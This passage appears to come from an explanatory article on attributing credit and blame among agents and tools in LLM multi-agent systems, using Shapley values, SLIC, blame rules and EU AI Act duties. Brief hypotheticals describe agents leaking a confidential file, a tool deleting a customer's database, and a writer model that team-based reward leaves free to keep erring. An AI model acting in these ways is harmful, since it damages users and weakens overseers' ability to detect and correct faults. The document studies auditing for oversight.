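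For a technology topic, the 90% of users with the fewest followers received 76.4% of the attribution. The top 10% received 24%, including 3.7% for the top 1%. When the researchers instead used 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, the same top 10% received 48%.

Much of that difference comes from sampling only visible users. Even for an outcome that is a simple average over users, the share of the top 1% rose by about 20 percentage points. For simple averages, though, multiplying all the sampled users' shares by one factor gives their shares in the full population. For other outcomes, there may be no such factor. Suppose three agents have values of 1, 1 and 2 and the outcome is their variance. With a baseline of 0, their shares are −1/2, −1/2 and 2. If we study only the first and third agents, their shares are −1 and 2, so the first agent's share doubles while the third's stays the same.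 Attributions in a small simulation may therefore be a poor guide to those in a large one.

The researchers acknowledge that these shares follow from the chosen formula and do not predict what would have happened if a user had left Bluesky. They also report that, in three simulations with language models, the method ranked agents in the same order as sampled Shapley values wherever sampling was feasible. But the method is hard to apply to a planner and its tools, because an output that either occurs or doesn't can't change gradually, and it isn't clear what half a tool call would be.

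### Shares from a single transcript

Semantic cooperative games avoid reruns in another way, by reading the coalition values out of one transcript. SLIC, the method that traces each point in the final answer back through the agents' messages, assumes that a grading rubric divides the score into separate items. The value of a coalition is then

v(S) = Σ ω(o) × f(o, S)

where the sum runs over the rubric items o that the answer satisfied, ω(o) is the number of points for an item, and f(o, S) is 1 if the agents in S supplied enough content to support it and 0 otherwise.

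*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates this with a medical team. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms. B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and recommend a lower drug dose. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and can come from A and B together or from C alone. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs A, B and D, but not C, because A and B already supply the diagnosis.

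| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (10 points) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Prescription (20 points) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

These shares provably equal the ordinary Shapley values under three assumptions: the score depends only on which agents take part, the transcript shows everything that affects the score, and no message hides another or changes its effect by arriving earlier or later. Together, these assumptions mean that the transcript must already contain the result of every coalition.

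Backup components break the second assumption. If the planner called search tool B1 and never needed its identical backup, B2, the transcript contains no contribution from B2. SLIC would give 1/2 each to the planner and B1 and nothing to B2, while the Shapley values from reruns are 2/3 for the planner and 1/6 for each search tool. SLIC's shares therefore don't show that the output depended on B1.

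When the researchers repeated their medical test with four agents instead of three, SLIC's rank correlation with exact Shapley values fell from 0.81 to 0.67, compared with 0.44 for leave-one-out. SLIC used about 14 model calls per case instead of 207. Some errors came from small differences in wording. One rubric item gave points for saying that a patient's ulcers might indicate leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. One agent said this should be strongly suspected, and another gave it as the diagnosis. Either answer earned the points in the exact calculation, but SLIC credited only the first agent.

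The researchers also tested whether the links SLIC found were real by removing the supposed source of a statement from an agent's input and running that agent again. This confirmed 149 of 160 links. The statement appeared in 96% of runs with the original input and in 2% after the removal. Rewording the input while keeping the source made no difference, so editing alone did not cause the drop. The test does not measure how many links SLIC misses.

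The results also depend on which model reads the transcript. The researchers compared four models with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 200 transcripts. The resulting shares had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, although two of the four models had only about 6% of their links in common with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often divided the same reasoning into different steps but credited it to the same agents. The sizes of the shares varied more than the rankings.

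## Where the axioms fail for oversight

Shares can mislead the person who has to act on them, even when they take little computation and are similar under every rule. Shapley's axioms describe how people might divide a profit, but someone who oversees an AI system may want to know what to repair, whom to penalize or which safeguard to trust. Every axiom has a drawback for those purposes.

### Efficiency and faults in the design

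Suppose a planner writes dates with the day first and a booking tool reads them with the month first. A customer asks for a car on 4 May and gets one on 5 April. Both components work as documented. Changing either one would have prevented the error, so the Shapley value assigns half the blame to each. The mistake was connecting them without setting a common date format, but the efficiency axiom divides all the blame among the listed components, and that decision is not one of them.

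The auditor can add the missing agreement as a third player. The error then requires all three players, so each gets 1/3 of the blame. Adding the test that nobody wrote and the confirmation page that nobody built reduces the planner's share to 1/5, much as duplicates dilute a search tool's credit. The auditor could keep adding omissions indefinitely, so the planner's share depends on how many the auditor thinks of. Harsanyi dividends describe this failure better. With only the two components as players, each has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1, so an engineer would know to look at the connection between them.

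The argument for efficiency is that a rule that must assign the full total of blame cannot leave nobody responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how blame can otherwise disappear in agent teams. An orchestrator has authority over the other agents but sees little of their reasoning, while each agent controls its own actions but lacks the wider context, so neither is clearly responsible. Human operators may then take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) points out that a rule that never blames anyone would satisfy every requirement on its basic list except efficiency.

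But efficiency guarantees only that some listed component gets the blame. That is enough for splitting a repair bill. For other purposes, an auditor can use a weaker requirement that Triantafyllou and colleagues call validity, under which the shares may add up to less than the total but never more. The auditor can then report the remainder separately as a fault of the design.

### Symmetry, duty and knowledge

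Suppose two agents each send half of a confidential file to the same address. The first knows that the address belongs to a competitor, but someone has told the second that it belongs to a colleague. The leak needs both halves, so the agents' marginal contributions are identical and the symmetry axiom requires equal blame, although only the first had a reason to refuse.

Blame can depend as much on a component's job as on the information it had. When a search agent misreported a company's number of employees and a checker missed the error, the Shapley value split the blame equally between them. Chen and colleagues would blame only the checker, because its job was to catch the error.

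An auditor can account for both without giving up symmetry by choosing, as the reference for each agent, one that does its duty given what it knows. In the leak, the first agent's reference refuses to send its half, while the second agent's reference sends its half, as the real agent did. The second agent is then a null player, and the first gets all the blame. The reference states now show the auditor's judgment about what each agent should have done, so other people can examine it.

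Keeping the axiom also limits favoritism. If components with equal effects could get unequal shares for any reason, whoever applied the rule could use a vendor's name or a job title to shift blame. With Owen values, they can already do this through their choice of partition. Duties recorded before the failure are a safer basis for unequal shares.

### Blame for doing most of the work

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that under the Shapley value, agents who contribute more to a task can end up with more of the blame. Suppose one agent handles 900 requests and makes 9 errors, while another handles 100 and makes 5. If we delete an agent, its requests go unanswered and its errors disappear, so the first agent gets 9/14 (64%) of the blame, although its error rate is 1% and the second agent's is 5%.

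The objection applies more to deletion than to the Shapley formula. If we replace each agent with a reference agent that errs in 1% of cases, instead of deleting it, the first agent gets no blame and the second is blamed for 4 errors. The reference agents would have made the other 10 errors too, so no agent is blamed for those unless the auditor thinks a 1% error rate is too lenient a standard.

Schölkopf and Jin study systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human reviewer. One of their examples is essay grading. They compare this arrangement, a, with one in which humans decide everything, a′:

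blame(a, a′) = γ × max(0, P(error under a) − P(error under a′))

The factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the blame if the AI saves money. If teachers alone misgrade 4% of essays, the combined system misgrades 6%, and γ is 0.5, the blame is 0.01. This discount might help a school decide whether to buy the system, but a student with a wrong grade doesn't benefit from the savings.

For a single error, they use different rules:

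| Would humans alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for a review? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The AI and whoever designed the rule for requesting reviews |
| Yes | Yes | The human reviewer |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the rule for requesting reviews |

The first row is too broad. The AI's answer may mislead a reviewer who would have been right without seeing it. The AI is then responsible under this row even though it requested review. That may be fair if its answer was careless, but Schölkopf and Jin's explanation, that requesting review would have prevented the error, does not fit this case.

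### Safeguards that the tests never exercised

Schölkopf and Jin deliberately break the null-player axiom in the last row of the table. If the human would have made the same error as the AI, asking for a review would have changed nothing, so the axiom would assign the AI no responsibility. They hold the AI responsible anyway, because by their standard it should always consider that a human might help.

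Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a similar conflict in traffic. One driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision that follows. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method that considers only outcomes assigns the blame to the driver who obeyed the law. If we instead compare each driver with a law-abiding one, neither driver's conduct made a difference, so the method clears both, including the one who ran the stop sign. Attribution by outcome therefore needs a separate check for broken rules, and Triantafyllou and colleagues present their outcome-based approach as a complement to rule-based ones.

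The null-player axiom causes a more practical problem when a safeguard is never triggered. Suppose a filter blocks commands that delete data, and an auditor runs a system 300 times without any agent attempting a deletion. The filter never changes the value of any coalition, so the axiom gives it a share of zero, the same share a broken filter would get. The agents could still attempt deletions in up to 1% of runs, since even at that rate, 300 runs would have about a 5% chance of including none. An engineer who removes components with zero shares would remove the filter.

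Shapley's axiom requires a zero only for a component that never changes anything, so the mistake here is in treating 300 ordinary runs as everything that could happen, not in the axiom itself. PlanCraft, the Minecraft benchmark that Lu and colleagues used, is better designed in this respect because it includes tasks that no agent can solve. One agent, the Validator, has a tool for declaring a task impossible, which could only do harm in a test without unsolvable tasks.

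Dropping the axiom would create other problems. Kamijo's two-step value gave a quarter of the credit to a logging tool that did nothing, and the same rule would give it a quarter of the blame for a leak. It would be better to keep the axiom, test each safeguard with attempts that should trigger it, and mark a safeguard as untested, instead of giving it a score of zero, if it never had to act.

### Rare harms in an average

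Additivity requires only that a tool's share in the total equal the sum of its shares in the individual tasks. It does not determine how much each failure should count. Suppose a new tool lets an agent finish 101 more tasks out of 10,000, but in one other task it deletes a customer's database. If the benchmark counts the deletion as one failed task, as an ordinary average over tasks does, the tool's leave-one-out score is +100 tasks. If the overseer decides that the deletion is as bad as 1,000 failed tasks, the score is −899.

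The same axiom, additivity, makes the problem easy to avoid. An auditor can score every transcript once for performance and once for harm, calculate separate shares without any additional runs, and combine them later with any weights. The result will match the shares calculated from the combined score. This does not work when the goal is not a sum of scores across tasks. If the requirement is that no deletion is ever allowed, one deletion violates it as completely as ten, so shares calculated task by task do not add up to the shares for violating the requirement.

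Lu and colleagues show how much a single score can hide. They audited MDTeamGPT, a simulated team of doctors in which GPT-5-mini plays every role. One agent triages the case and assigns it to specialists, who discuss it for up to six rounds before a lead physician summarizes the discussion. One reviewer stores the team's reasoning for future cases, and another checks the result for safety and ethics. The researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5 27B in one role at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy on 100 questions and ethical reasoning on another 200.

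Ranking the agents by accuracy gave nearly the opposite order from ranking them by ethics score. Replacing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain of any role. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered both scores, accuracy by 0.010 and ethics by 0.08. Combining the two scores into one would have hidden the specialists' mixed effect, because the gain in ethics would have partly canceled the loss in accuracy.

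The researchers then replaced the models used for the specialists, the triage agent and the reviewer that stores reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy stayed the same. Removing three agents, in the order suggested by the deletion results, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. A role can therefore be valuable even if the model filling it does worse on ethics than a substitute would.

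These numbers are small. A change of 0.010 in accuracy is one answer in 100, and 0.06 in ethics is about 12 answers in 200. Replacing three models also produced a smaller gain than replacing the specialists' model alone, so the effects were not additive. The audit is good evidence that the choice of outcome matters, but weaker evidence about any particular agent.

### Four requirements that no rule can meet

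So far each axiom has had a reasonable defense. Combined with one more requirement that an overseer might want, however, they contradict each other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measure blame against the best that the components could have done. Δ(S) is how much the system's return, its expected total score, would have risen if the components in S had behaved as well as possible while the others behaved as they actually did. The loss to divide is Δ(N). They add a new requirement, performance monotonicity, under which a component's blame must not rise if it changes its behavior, the others keep theirs, and the system does at least as well as before. They prove that no rule satisfies this together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, which they call invariance.

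Two safeguards that must both act are enough for a proof. The return is 1 if both act and 0 otherwise.

1. If neither acts, the loss is 1. Neither safeguard could have reduced it alone, but both together could have. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets a blame of 1/2.
2. If only the first acts, the return is still 0. The second could have removed the loss by acting, but nothing the first could do would improve the result. The first is a null player, so its blame is 0.
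3. As long as the second does not act, the return is 0 whatever the first does. Each of the first safeguard's choices therefore does at least as well as the other, and monotonicity requires equal blame for both. But 1/2 is not equal to 0.

This proof depends on a tie, but the original proof works even if monotonicity applies only to real improvements. In a version of its example, two agents can each do nothing, apply a quick patch or make a full repair. The return is 0 if both do nothing, 0.9 if either applies the patch, which prevents a full repair, and 2 otherwise. If both do nothing, the loss is 2 and each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent applies the patch, the loss falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve anything, so it gets 0 and the first gets the full 1.1, which is more blame than before even though it improved the result.

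The Shapley value also penalizes an improvement in the example with two safeguards if acting alone costs a small amount e. When only the first acts, the return is −e. If it stops, the return rises to 0, but its Shapley blame rises from e/2 to 1/2. This table shows three rules for e = 0.1:

| Rule | First acts alone: blame of first | First acts alone: blame of second | Neither acts: blame of each |
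|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Leave-one-out satisfies performance monotonicity because a component's blame is the best result it could have achieved minus the actual result, and its own behavior affects only the actual result. But when neither safeguard acts, leave-one-out assigns no blame to any component.

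The Shapley value is not obviously wrong here. A safeguard that keeps working after its partner has failed is doing its job, and the system is protected as soon as the partner recovers. A rule that rewards the safeguard for stopping makes it easier for both to stay off. But if the return already includes everything the overseer cares about, −0.1 is worse than 0, and a rule that penalizes the improvement gives components a reason to do worse. The case for performance monotonicity therefore depends on whether the measured return includes the value of keeping a safeguard ready.

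### Average participation

The third rule in the table is the alternative that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose. Call a component pivotal if it changes the value of at least one coalition. For every nonempty coalition T, the rule divides Δ(T) equally among the pivotal members, then averages over all coalitions:

β(i) = Σ Δ(T) / [ (2^n − 1) × p(T) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition T that contains i, and p(T) is the number of pivotal components in T. A component that is not pivotal gets 0.

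When neither safeguard acts, only the two acting together could have prevented the loss of 1. The pair is one of three nonempty coalitions, and its members split its share equally, so each safeguard's blame is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. When the first acts alone, it adds 0.1 to the loss, and its blame is 1/3 × (0.1 + 1.1/2), or about 0.22. If it stops acting, its blame falls to 1/6, as performance monotonicity requires.

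The rule satisfies symmetry and the null-player axiom but not efficiency. The shares add up to the average of Δ(T) over all nonempty coalitions, so when neither safeguard acts, two thirds of the loss remains unassigned. The rule also satisfies performance monotonicity only between situations with the same pivotal components. If acting alone costs nothing, the first safeguard is not pivotal when it acts, and its blame is 0. With any cost above zero, it becomes pivotal and its blame jumps to at least 1/6. This is a serious weakness for systems built on language models, because random variation between runs makes nearly every component look slightly pivotal. The rule can also blame a component for failures that belong mostly to others. At a cost of 0.1, the first safeguard would save only 0.1 by not acting, but its blame is more than 0.2.

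In one experiment, four agents moved through a graph with an upper and a lower level. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. At each step, the team gained a point if the combined weight of the agents choosing the lower level reached a threshold, and lost a point otherwise. Every agent always chose the upper level. Thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 meant that at least one, two, three or four agents had to change. The weights determine how much of the loss each rule assigns:

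| Agents that must change | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf value | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 125% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 13% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

Average participation never assigns more blame than the actual loss, but it assigns the least when fixing a failure takes the most coordination. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried a rule that caps a group's blame at what the group could have fixed by itself, but it assigned no blame once a fix required two agents to change together.

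A second experiment resembled oversight more closely. One agent moved through a grid with dangerous cells, and another could override its moves for a small penalty. The overseeing agent planned its interventions using a model of how often the first agent made mistakes. It performed best when that model was accurate, so a rule that encourages good performance should assign it the least blame in that case. This held for leave-one-out and average participation, but under the Shapley and Banzhaf values the overseeing agent received less blame when its model was wrong in certain ways.

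### Blame when behavior is uncertain

These calculations assume that the auditor knows how every component behaves. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this from logs, and errors can put blame on the wrong component. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor working from estimates must never assign a component more blame than the same rule would give with full information. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person.

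The method satisfies the requirement by calculating each component's blame under every pattern of behavior that fits the evidence and assigning the component the lowest result. The same approach works for other kinds of uncertainty. When a checker approved a writer's false claim, the Shapley value assigned p/2 of the blame to the checker and 1 − p/2 to the writer, where p is the proportion of such errors that a reference checker catches. If the auditor knows only that p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest possible shares are 0.30 for the checker and 0.55 for the writer, which leaves 0.15 of the blame unassigned.

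In the experiments, calculating Shapley values from a single best estimate of the agents' behavior usually blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with uncertainty. The cautious version never blamed an agent too much, but the total blame it assigned fell as uncertainty grew. The cautious version of leave-one-out assigned no blame, even when the estimates had only small errors. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that too little blame is also a problem, since agents that face smaller penalties have less reason to improve. The guarantee against excessive blame fails if the agents' real behavior lies outside the range that the auditor considered possible.

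### Shares as training rewards

Incentives matter most when developers use attribution to train the components, as in SHARP. If a model learns from its share of the credit, it can exploit any flaw in the attribution rule.

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, train one model inside a team whose other models stay fixed. They start from leave-one-out. The reward for an attempt at a question is the team's score R minus b, the average score of the team without the model. Their training method makes several attempts at each question and compares each reward with the average. This cancels b:

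(R − b) − average of (R − b) = R − average of R

For example, suppose the team scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 in four attempts, and would average 0.6 without the model. Subtracting 0.6 from each score gives rewards of 0.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6, which average −0.1. The differences from that average are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the same as for the raw scores, so the researchers don't need to run the team without the model.

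The team's score without the model, b, does not depend on what the model does, so the model can earn more leave-one-out credit only by making the real team do better. The Shapley value also counts performance in smaller teams, so a model trained on it can earn credit for behavior that helps only in teams that nobody will deploy.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B alongside three larger models, using eight benchmarks and three methods of combining the models' work. Training on the team's score produced the best team in 21 of 24 settings and beat the untrained model in all 24. The average gain was 4.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method.

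Training the model on its own answers usually helped the team too, but not always. In one setting, it raised the model's score on a multilingual benchmark by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems that none of the models had trained on, two versions of this training lowered the team's score by 20 and 25 points relative to the untrained baseline, while training on the team's score raised it by 7.5.

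A separate comparison by Feng and colleagues also suggests that a component's quality alone poorly predicts what it adds. In 12 of 15 groups of experiments, a model's own score had no statistically significant relationship with its leave-one-out contribution, and in the other three the relationship was weak. Redundancy among strong models probably explains part of this.

Rewarding the team's result has a drawback for oversight, because a model gets full reward for a wrong answer if the team still gets the question right. Suppose a writer makes an error in every attempt and a checker always catches it. Every attempt scores 1, so the writer has no incentive to stop making the error, and the system depends entirely on the checker. A developer who wants each layer to be safe by itself has to reward that separately, even though doing so does not improve the team's score.

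### Duties by role in EU law

Law often assigns duties by role before anything goes wrong, an approach that symmetry excludes. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a bank assembles a lending system from other companies' models and runs it under its own name, the bank is the provider. Its duties would not shrink if an attribution method assigned only 5% of the bad decisions to the bank's own code.

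*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyzes the Act's division of duties using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Marginal contributions are relevant to control because they measure what would have happened if a party's component had been different. They don't measure what the party could have foreseen or how much it earned.

The provider role can also pass to another company. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.25*, this happens if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access. A company's duties can therefore depend on whose name is on the product, even if the software is identical.

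The amended fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with models, tools, services or components to agree in writing on the necessary information, capabilities and technical access. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let providers meet their obligations when they depend on other companies, but adds that supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the AI Act defines. Such agreements could also make attribution easier, since an auditor needs technical access to a component to replace it and rerun the system.

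These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 25 applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI in products that have their own safety legislation, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

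The law can also depart from efficiency when harm has already occurred. Under joint and several liability, each party is liable for the whole loss, as Suzy and Billy would each be for the bottle they broke. The parties' liabilities, like degrees of responsibility, can therefore add up to more than the total. Shares that add up to one become useful afterwards, when the party that paid tries to recover part of the money from the others.
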